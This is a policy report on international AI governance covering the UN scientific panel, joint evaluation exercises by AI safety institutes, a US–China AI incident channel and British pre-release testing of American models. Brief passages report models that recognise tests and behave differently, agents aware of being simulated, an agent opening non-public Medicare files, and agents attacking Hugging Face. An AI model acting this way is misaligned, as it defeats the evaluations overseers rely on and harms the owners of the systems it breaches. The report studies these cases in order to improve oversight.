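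Whoever chooses the members has some influence over which risks the panel emphasises, and a report that focuses on loss of control over AI systems will suggest different laws from one focused on child safety or unequal access. Governments began to press their own priorities on the day of the vote. China's representative urged the panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries with little AI expertise, as a "core issue", and Iran's asked that developing countries be heard. Both requests are reasonable, but they show that governments will try to influence the agenda even when they cannot edit the text.

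Giving the chair full discretion doesn't remove this problem, because the chair then makes the choice. In 2026 Bengio's team narrowed the International AI Safety Report to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped several subjects from the previous edition, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The team gave the UN panel's broader work as one reason. The UN panel covers human rights, culture and child safety, so the two reports together cover more risks than either does alone.

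The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel share several experts. Besides Bengio, panel members Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf were senior advisers to the 2026 report, and Balaraman Ravindran, also on the panel, was India's nominee for the 2025 edition. Agreement between the panel's report and the Safety Report is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate groups of experts would be.

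Some critics who do not object to international assessment also doubt the panel's independence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, argue that the report does not settle how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. The report does say that members must not seek or accept instructions from governments or anyone else, and that the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on matters of substance. It also names Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as donors. These safeguards are sensible, but outsiders also need to see how members handle evidence and settle disagreements. Britain, which voted for the panel, asked the members in February to agree on and publish procedures for both.

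The American representative's remaining objection was that the UN should not "attempt to regulate or stifle" AI. According to UN News (2026), the panel will not make or enforce rules or tell governments which policies to adopt. This is accurate, but the UN clearly hopes that some kind of regulation will follow. At the launch of the preliminary report, Guterres warned governments about AI advancing "without shared rules" and told them "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026).

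The founding resolution also connects the panel's work to negotiations. The panel presents its annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting of governments and other interested groups that first convened in Geneva in July 2026. Mila expects the second Dialogue to take place in New York in May 2027, and its co-chairs must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. Even the preliminary report comes close to a recommendation when it calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists.

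A government that opposes all international regulation of AI has some reason to see the UN panel as a first step, since climate treaties followed the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. But it could still refuse each later step. The more immediate drawback is the embarrassment a critical report can cause at home, which is small compared with admitting inspectors or waiting for a foreign permit.

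A state therefore seems to give up very little sovereignty by accepting this function. Some states may still refuse, because a government also considers what it gets in return. The preliminary report notes that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and for them a free assessment by 40 specialists is valuable. The United States has most of the leading developers and its own testing centre, so it probably learns much less from the panel. Even a minor objection may be enough for it to vote no, especially as doing so has few consequences for it.

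### What published evidence cannot establish

States accept these assessments because they expose little, but this also limits what the assessments can find out. Companies keep private much of what they know about their training data, safety problems and internal tests, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the leading companies also have internal systems more capable than those the public can use. An assessment based on public sources can describe the dangers of models in general but cannot establish whether a particular unreleased model is dangerous.

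The International AI Safety Report often has to rely on companies' own figures. For example, the 2026 edition cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The report's experts cannot check this estimate because they do not have the conversations. The UN panel is in a similar position. It cites Anthropic's technical report on its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These policies set out what the companies intend to do, but outsiders would need internal records to verify that they did it.

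Independent scientists cannot fill the gap by repeating the work. The cost of developing a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Evidence from everyday use is also limited. The 2026 report finds that a lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to judge how well companies' safety practices work.

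Publication also takes time. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, it would double roughly two or three times between annual reports. Thematic briefs and interim updates can shorten the delay, but they still depend on what developers and researchers choose to publish.

More disclosure would help with many of these problems, but not all. Some models can now distinguish tests from real use and behave differently as a result, so even a company's complete internal records might misrepresent how its model would behave once in use. Outside experts would need to investigate this by testing the model themselves, preferably before its release, with methods that other governments trust.

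## Shared test methods in the joint exercises of AI safety institutes

Two government institutes can put the same questions to the same model and get different scores. Unless they can find out why, neither has much reason to rely on the other's results. A network of AI safety institutes has published three joint exercises since 2024 on the causes of such differences.

### The network and its members

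At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link their AI safety institutes, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. The UK AI Security Institute lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, so the network's record is evidence only of what mostly friendly governments will share with each other.

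In December 2025, after talks in San Diego, the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted the missing word, which Britain and the United States had already removed from the names of their own institutes. The new name arguably describes the work better, because the exercises compared ways of measuring models and never cleared one for release.

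### How a joint exercise runs

The members first choose a model and some benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a method for scoring the answers. Then they translate the tasks and sometimes rewrite them. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how questions written for chatbots were turned into tasks for agents in the July 2025 exercise. "How can I do this" became "do this for me", and the testers wrote imitation software tools so that an AI agent that agreed to commit fraud could not defraud anyone.

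One or more institutes then run the model. They must settle many small details, such as how much randomness to allow in its answers, how long an answer may be and how to word the instructions. A second AI model, called a judge, usually grades the answers, and people who speak the language check its grades. Finally, the institutes compare results and, if these differ, can exchange code and records of the model's answers to trace the cause.

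The table sets out the main tests. The February 2025 exercise also had a cybersecurity strand, which Britain led.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks: school mathematics, reading comprehension and questions in 14 languages | United States, United Kingdom and Singapore |
| Harmful requests, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | About 700 prompts in up to ten languages | Singapore; Japan and Australia also ran one language each |
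| Fraud and data leaks by agents, July 2025 | A large closed model and a smaller open one, both unnamed | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations |
| Hacking puzzles for agents, July 2025 | Two unnamed open models | 119 tasks from two public benchmarks | United Kingdom, European Union and Australia |

### What the testers disagreed about

The three institutes got different scores on the pilot's mathematics test, although all of them showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason in steps. The American and Singaporean teams even used the same eight examples. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports scores of 89.9% for Singapore, 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States. The teams found that they had set different limits on the length of answers and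 extracted the final number in different ways. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

The three teams deliberately wrote different instructions for the reading comprehension test. The American team spent extra time improving its instructions, and the model scored 82.7 with them on a scale that combines precision with completeness. It scored 77.5 with Singapore's instructions and 73.3 with Britain's. Debugging would not remove this gap, because the teams had chosen to put different amounts of effort into bringing out the model's best performance. A tester looking for a dangerous ability would normally want the highest score that a determined user could reach, while one interested in ordinary use might prefer plain instructions.

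*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on the February 2025 exercise, which tested two models in ten languages. Human graders found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English. The judge model disagreed with the human graders on more than 5% of responses in six of the languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Most often, the tested model had opened with a warning and then given the harmful information anyway, and the judge model had rated the response acceptable because of the warning.

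Human graders also disagreed with each other. The French grader thought the model's description of ways to disable copyright protection was detailed enough to act on, but the English grader thought a similar answer was not. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese responses under Canadian law and found that one prompt could not test whether the model would help infringe copyright, because it concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. Better software would not settle cases like these, because the right grade depends on national law or on a judgement about how much detail is too much.

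Agents proved harder to grade than chatbots. In the fraud and data-leak tests, Seah and colleagues report an average pass rate of 46% for the closed model and 23% for the open one. These rates reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless job or using its tools incorrectly. In English, about 30% of the harmless jobs failed in execution. The two judge models disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The institutes ran each combination of model and language only once, so small differences between languages mean little.

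The hacking tests were more encouraging. The British, European and Australian teams changed one setting at a time and found that rewording the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference. More randomness worsened the performance of one of the two models. The choice of benchmark affected the results far more than any setting did, which suggests that institutes can tolerate some differences in procedure if they agree on the tasks. But both models did so badly on the harder benchmark that any effect of the settings may have been hard to detect.

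*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later exercises published by October 2026. Much more capable models have replaced the ones tested, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the grading problems remain. The network has turned to written guidance. It has since met in Seoul and issued a best-practice document, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. In autumn 2026 the signatories of the Paris Call promised a common evaluation framework that would draw on the network's work, the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reported.

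### What members had to reveal

Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 all have public weights, as did both models in the July 2025 hacking tests. Any institute with enough chips could download and run them without asking the developer or its government. Most of the tasks also came from public benchmarks, so for most of this work, no state or company had to reveal any secrets.

Unlike the other models tested, the closed model in the fraud tests did not have public weights, but testing it probably also involved little exposure. The testers needed to send it tasks and observe what it did, which paying customers of a released model can normally do.

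Members would expose more if they began to share tests for more dangerous abilities. A good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon contains information about how to build one, and may also reveal what a government's own specialists know. The exercises avoided this problem by testing models on school mathematics, fraud and published hacking puzzles, so their success does not show that governments would share the tests that matter most to national security.

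### Accepting another state's result

Suppose Japan let any model that passed a British test go on sale in Japan without further examination. Even if Japan had helped write the test, British officials would decide whether each model passed. If Britain accepted Japanese results in return, this would be mutual recognition. Governments already do something similar for goods such as electrical equipment, where a laboratory in the exporting country can certify that a product meets the importing country's rules.

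The table compares the two functions for a state that hosts a frontier developer. The entries for recognition apply if two states have a binding agreement and each tests its own developers' models.

| Dimension | Agreeing how to measure | Accepting a partner's pass at home |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Low: members choose which exercises to join | High: the state must admit a model that has passed |
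| Precision | Medium: an exercise fixes the tasks and grading guides, but only for that exercise | Medium: the parties can name the tests, but cannot foresee what new models will do |
| Delegation | Low: the leading institutes write the guides, but nobody has to use them elsewhere | Medium: the partner's institute applies the standard to each model |
| Exposure | Low: most of the models and tasks are public | Low: each institute examines only its own country's models |
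| Reversibility | Low: a member can skip the next exercise | Medium: the state can leave, but cannot recall an open model that people have already downloaded |
| Final decision | Low: no exercise decides whether a model may be released | Medium: the partner decides ordinary cases, although the state may keep an emergency power to refuse |

Again leaving out precision, recognition costs a state more sovereignty on four dimensions and at least as much on the fifth. A state could reduce this cost by accepting its partner's measurements but applying its own pass mark. It would then rely on foreign staff to run the test properly, but would still decide how much risk to allow.

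Even this version, which takes less sovereignty from states, requires a lot of trust. If the pilot's reading test had measured a dangerous ability, and governments had agreed to block any model that scored above 80, the American team would have blocked Llama 3.1 and the British team would have cleared it, though both used the same benchmark. A recognition agreement would have to specify how hard testers must try, and each side would need a way to check that the other had done so. Developers also update their models often, so a pass for one version may be weak evidence about the next.

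No state appears to have accepted another state's test of a frontier model as valid for its own market. Few could, because almost none of the governments that Schwab and colleagues surveyed require such tests, and without a requirement there is no regulatory decision to hand over. The closest partners have also kept their joint work separate from market approval. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the American and British institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" of OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024 and gave their findings to OpenAI.

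Recognition might even appeal to a country without a frontier developer. The country could require a foreign institute's approval by law and gain a safeguard it could not provide itself. But it would depend on that institute to look for the risks that matter locally, in the languages its people speak.

### Whether the United States withdrew

American participation in the exercises fell quickly. The US institute helped to lead the pilot and was the only one to run the test in 14 languages. Adan and colleagues found that its only recorded contribution to the second exercise was comments on the cybersecurity analysis. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* does not list the United States among the participants in the third exercise.

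The United States stopped running models in the published exercises but continued to influence the methods. Participation was voluntary from the start, and staying out of one exercise did not end American membership, so it would be too strong to call this a withdrawal from joint testing commitments. The United States hosted the network's December 2025 meeting in San Diego, where members discussed automated testing. In February 2026 NIST, which houses the US testing centre, noted that the preliminary consensus reflected many of the centre's own efforts, including its draft guidance on benchmarks. Even in the third exercise, the testers ran the harder hacking benchmark with software that the US centre had written.

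Agreement on measurement methods receives the same scores as a joint scientific report on the five dimensions used for comparison. Yet the United States voted against the UN's scientific panel in the same month that NIST published its account. The scores cannot explain why the United States treated the two differently. A more likely explanation is that, in the network, American engineers can influence methods that other governments may adopt, while at the UN the United States had one vote among 193.

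### Common tests with common faults

A poor shared method can do harm because a fault that might have affected one country's results affects those of every country using it. Developers can train their models towards a known test, and institutes that replace the test can no longer compare new results with old ones.

The third exercise gives some grounds for this worry. Its automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India has no institute in the network. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks and graded the Kiswahili responses, but Singapore ran the tasks and supplied the grading guide. As Adan and colleagues point out, the people best placed to notice bad grading in these languages had the least control over the graders. The records do not prove that this caused the errors. National wealth alone does not explain which countries run the models, because the reports do not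 record Canada running one in any exercise either.

The institutes have so far treated their tests as provisional. In February 2025 the Japanese graders could see which model they were grading and what the judge had decided, and they warned that this might bias them. By July the organisers had moved the judge's verdicts off the main grading sheet and added a second judge. France also tried different instructions for the judge after noticing that the original ones made it work out something the testers already knew. Members remain free to use other tests at home.

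This reply holds as long as nothing important depends on the scores. If a pass gave a company access to several markets, any change to the test could help one developer and hurt another, and governments would have to negotiate corrections that engineers now make between exercises. Mutual recognition would therefore make a weak test both more harmful and harder to replace.

Models could still recognise the shared tests even if the tests were improved. In the fraud tests, Seah and colleagues counted at least seven cases in English where an agent seemed aware that it was in a simulation. A model that recognised a common test could mislead every institute that relied on it. The institutes would be less exposed to this risk if they agreed on how to run, grade and report tests but each kept some of its own tasks secret.

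## Incident notification between the United States and China

China is outside the network of AI safety institutes, but in September 2026 it apparently agreed with the United States to set up a channel for either government to tell the other about an AI incident, such as an agent breaking into a foreign computer system. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, call the agreement the most concrete result of that month's summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

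### What the two governments announced

The US and Chinese leaders' two-day meeting in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The White House published a fact sheet announcing a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The Chinese foreign ministry used almost the same words but kept the term AI, according to the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Both governments also announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November.

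The two texts leave out nearly everything an official would need to use the channel. The fact sheet does not define an incident, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Nobody knows what kind of notification each side would give the other, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. As of mid-November, the governments had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They have not published a deadline either. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state media, lists the deadline among the points still to settle, along with which incidents to report, what information to share and what to do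 about a government that fails to report.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, has said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. This suggests the duty to warn would fall on the country whose developer built the model, wherever the damage occurred. But "prompt" could mean an hour or a month, and each government would decide for itself which incidents were serious.

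### The November talks

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). The understanding on military AI did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It concerns how armies use AI, so it does not settle any of the open questions about the incident channel.

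Officials were to take up those questions in the separate dialogue. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網), gives the dialogue's date as 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as upcoming, and neither government had published terms for the channel by then.

Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the first dialogue in September, and officials prepared the next one through the two countries' trade talks. Trade negotiators already meet often, which is an advantage. But a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt the AI talks too, and trade negotiators are unlikely to know how an AI agent escaped its test environment. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that both countries pair senior officials with technical experts, partly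 because a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled. It also recommends limiting the dialogue to a modest exchange of technical practices and leaving out export controls.

### What a notification system needs

Governments can notify each other only of incidents they know about, so companies must first be required to report incidents to their own government. Lee and Hedlin found that no federal law or regulation specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents, and that bills to require this have stalled in Congress. The White House accord on super intelligence commits its signatories to find and fix security problems but does not require them to notify a regulator.

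On 9 October 2026 the administration's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, stated that developers must report security incidents. If companies comply, the US government will have incident information to send China through the channel. But the Force is not a regulator, and Lee and Hedlin argue that its recommendations would need to be backed by enforceable measures. Until the government adopts such measures, it is unclear what penalty a company would face for not reporting.

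Beijing has much more power over its companies than Washington has over its own. China's internet regulator has recently required behavioural controls, safety tests and protection against loss of control. But Lee and Hedlin point out that several ministries and agencies share oversight of AI, and China has no central body that specialises in AI safety. An American official with an urgent warning might therefore not know whom to call.

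The two governments also need a threshold for reporting incidents. If it is too low, officials will receive so many reports that they may overlook an important one, and if it is too high, they may hear only about disasters that are already in the news. Specialists who spoke to VOA suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that read a few government files without authorisation would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's.

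Each side needs a contact point staffed at all hours by people who can understand the message. Most AI incidents would need engineers first, whereas the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow served the leaders. Triolo expects that some technical staff would have to work on this full-time, perhaps inside existing safety institutes. The American testing centre might struggle to provide them, since Lee and Hedlin put its annual budget at only $15 million, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would send some incidents quickly to the leaders, such as those affecting the systems that control nuclear weapons.

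The information a government discloses also needs protection, because a report may describe an unrepaired weakness or confirm that a company has a model nobody outside knew about. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in periods of high tension, but that whether it lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

### Reporting rules that already exist

Governments long ago accepted a binding duty to report disease outbreaks. Under the 2005 International Health Regulations, a government assesses an outbreak on its territory with four questions: whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO)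 within 24 hours of its assessment. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents contains a comparable duty.

The Regulations also let the WHO act on press reports and other unofficial sources by asking a government to verify them. The government must reply, or at least acknowledge the request, within 24 hours. If it does not cooperate, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries when the danger justifies it. A government therefore does not fully control what others learn about an outbreak, although the WHO cannot enter a laboratory without permission or penalize a late reply.

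The European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines that start when a developer learns its model was involved. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

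In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published a common framework for what a report on an AI incident could include. It lists 29 items, seven of which are mandatory for a complete report. The framework is voluntary and sets no deadline for reporting. Such a format would still help the US–China channel, because two governments that record the same event differently may not realise it is the same event.

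### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. The table shows when other designs would have required a report. It assumes, generously, that OpenAI learned of the breach only on 31 August. For the health design, it also assumes that OpenAI would have had to tell the US government the same day, and that the US government would have had the 48 hours that the health rules allow for a national assessment.

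| Design | Who would have told whom | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | OpenAI would have told the EU's AI Office | 5 September, if this was a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Rule modelled on the health regulations | OpenAI would have told Washington, which would have told an international body | 3 September |
| OECD framework | Nobody would have had to report | None |
| US–China channel, if the portal had been Chinese and the channel already open | Washington would have told Beijing, if it thought the incident serious enough | None published |

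Even these dates depend on how officials classify the event. It is unclear whether reading files in Australia would count as a serious incident under European law. The health questions, adapted to AI, probably give a clearer answer. The breach was unexpected and had already crossed a border, so two of the answers are yes even if the damage was slight. American state law might well not have covered it. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but its definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and increases in catastrophic risk.

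The designs also differ in whether they would have informed Australia. The European rule would have informed Brussels, and the US–China channel includes only those two countries. The reporting requirement that the US task force announced on 9 October came too late for this case and would have informed only Washington. Australia learned of the incident from the company.

A strict deadline would not have shortened the first 44 to 74 of the 84 days, because OpenAI did not yet know what its agent had done, and every deadline in the table starts only once a company or government knows about an incident. To shorten that period, a government would have to require developers to monitor their agents and review the logs. Such a rule would regulate how companies work rather than what they report.

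### How much sovereignty a state gives up

The score depends mainly on who decides that an incident is worth reporting. The table compares the channel, as the two governments have described it, with a treaty that copies the health regulations and gives an outside body the right to ask questions.

| Dimension | Each government decides what to report | An outside body can demand information |
|---|---|---|
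| Obligation | Low: the leaders announced a channel, not a legal duty to use it | High: the treaty requires notice and answers |
| Precision | Low: no text defines an incident | Medium: the questions and deadlines are fixed, but "serious" leaves room for judgement |
| Delegation | Low: no third party has a role | Medium: the body can seek verification, but cannot impose a penalty |
| Exposure | Low: each side chooses what to reveal | Medium: the state must discuss failures that it might have kept quiet |
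| Reversibility | Low: either side can stop answering | Medium: a state can leave, but others keep what they learned |
| Final decision | Low: the state and its developer decide how to respond | Low: the body cannot order a model offline |

Without precision, the channel scores the same as a joint scientific report. States give up more sovereignty under the treaty than under voluntary pre-release testing by a foreign institute, because the treaty scores higher on obligation and delegation and no lower on anything else. Incident notification can therefore be one of the easiest functions for a state to accept or one of the harder ones.

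The United States has so far accepted only a channel with no third party. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported talks with China but warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reported. In July 2025 Washington also rejected amendments to the International Health Regulations, partly on sovereignty grounds. A direct channel avoids this objection, which may help explain why the administration could agree to one with its main rival a few months after voting against the UN's scientific panel.

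### Whether rivals would use it

A sceptic would expect both governments to stay silent about a serious accident. Beijing would learn something from an American report about what American models can do and where their safeguards fail. Washington might use a Chinese report as another argument for restricting chips. Bessent has already called Chinese models "dangerous" and blamed them for cyberattacks, and the Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

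The record of other channels supports the sceptic. Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that the two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore it but made only limited use of it. Legal duties do not guarantee a fast response. The WHO asked China about the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 1 January 2020. The rules required a first reply within 24 hours, but the WHO's timeline shows that it received information on 3 January.

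The best reply is that silence can also endanger the country that keeps quiet. Suppose the Medicare portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry. Chinese investigators might have found the intrusion in June, traced it to an American company and had no explanation for weeks. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, finds it unclear how either government would assure the other after such an incident that no deliberate attack was under way. In such a case Washington would have a strong reason to call first. It would also reveal little, because Beijing would already have the evidence from its own computers and would need to hear only that the intrusion was accidental and had stopped.

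Beijing might not believe the message, since a government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident. Regular exchanges about minor incidents might make a later denial more credible, which is a reason to start with a low threshold for notification. VOA's experts suggested that the two governments begin by sharing information about recent incidents and their own safety practices.

This reply covers only incidents that the other country can see. It does not cover a model that deceives its testers inside a laboratory, or an agent like those that attacked Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models, if developers stop it before it reaches a foreign system. A warning might help the other country prevent a similar incident, but a government that kept quiet would run little risk of discovery. The channel will therefore probably be more useful for calming a crisis than for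 giving early warning of a dangerous model.

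## British access to unreleased American models, and access to weights

A government that wants to learn about a dangerous model before its release can ask the developer to let it test the model. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested unreleased American models since 2024 under voluntary agreements. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked two developers to withhold new models from the institute. In October Britain announced that its access would continue.

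### How Britain got access

In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test advanced models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff, according to the UK AI Security Institute. The first joint test of an unreleased model that the British institute lists was that November, on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The British institute also deals directly with developers. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) report in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that it assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

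This access became more valuable as models got better at hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic considered its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release but let the institute test it, according to CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*. No other government body outside the United States received the model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

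In June the US government began to take more control over who could use such models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes an executive order that sets up a voluntary preview of new models for the US government, before any other partner sees them. A classified threshold determines which models it covers. Ten days after the order, the government issued the export directive that led Anthropic to shut down two models for everyone. In a debate transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one member of the House of Lords said that Anthropic had been given less than 90 minutes to comply, and a minister said that the British institute had been able to examine both models before their release.

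### The dispute of September and October 2026

On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved American organisations. The Financial Times then reported that the British institute had not received the model beforehand, the first time a developer had withheld a major model from it before launch, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Some British officials suspected that the Trump administration had asked for the model to be withheld but had no confirmation, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which summarises the newspaper's report. Anthropic said only that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad.

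On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the institute until the US government had reviewed them. Politico cited two unnamed sources, a senior US official and another person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers, Politico reports*. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The official said Washington wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

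The British government replied that AI risks "do not stop at national borders" and that it was working closely with Washington. It also had a practical reason to want early access, because two government pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. CEPA argues that governments do not want to rely on companies' own safety claims or on classified American assessments.

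On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Courtney Rozen wrote that neither the administration nor the two companies immediately responded when Reuters asked about it. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits the change to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. On 12 October Narayan said publicly that Britain had worked with the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before their release.

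| Claim | Where it first appeared | What officials have confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| The institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before release | Financial Times | Confirmed by the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, in a letter to a parliamentary committee |
| The White House asked developers to hold new models back | Politico | Confirmed to Bloomberg by an unnamed British official |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of that request | Suspicion among British officials | Not confirmed |
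| The White House dropped the request | The Telegraph | Narayan confirmed that Britain would have access |

Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that the British official confirmed the request, so it very likely happened. It is less clear how strictly the policy applied. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September, although the US official had described a policy covering every new frontier model. American reviewers may have finished with Astra first, or the White House may have applied the policy unevenly.

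It is also unclear whether access has resumed in practice. By 17 November the institute had published no evaluation of a newer American model. This is weak evidence that access is still blocked, because Narayan told Parliament in January that the British government does not give a "running commentary" on the models it tests (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### Why a low legal cost did not protect the arrangement

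Voluntary testing scores low on obligation, delegation and the final decision, which made the arrangement easy to accept but left Britain with no legal claim when Anthropic withheld a model. A developer can refuse access for its own reasons or because the US government asks or orders it to.

The US official gave exposure as the reason. That concern applies to the case where a medium score looked too low, in which a model can break into networks its home government has not yet secured. Even if Washington completely trusted the British testers, it might want fewer people to know about an unfixed weakness.

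Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, expects a more lasting change. TNW reports that he argues Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British-led network of testers could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The quick reversal fits a temporary security review better than a settled policy of exclusion. But if lobbying caused the reversal, a later administration or a worse dispute could end the access again. Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", NDTV Profit reported.

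Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wants governments to make independent testing mandatory. This would help with models that companies want to sell in Britain, since refusing a test would mean losing customers there. It would probably not have helped with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. The European Union's AI Office already has legal power to demand access to general-purpose models. The EU's cybersecurity agency, a separate body, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, and did not have Mythos 5.1 at that point.

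### Six levels of access

So far, "access" has mostly meant sending questions and tasks to a model on the developer's servers. An examiner could also be allowed to see or change much more of the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, where the examiner sees only the model's inputs and outputs, from grey-box access to some of its internal workings and white-box access to all of them.

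The table divides access into six levels. The scores are for voluntary arrangements, so obligation, delegation and the final decision are low at every level. As before, a high score on reversibility means the state cannot easily undo the arrangement.

| Level of access | What a foreign examiner learns or gets | Exposure | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to a hosted model | Its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning | Medium | Medium |
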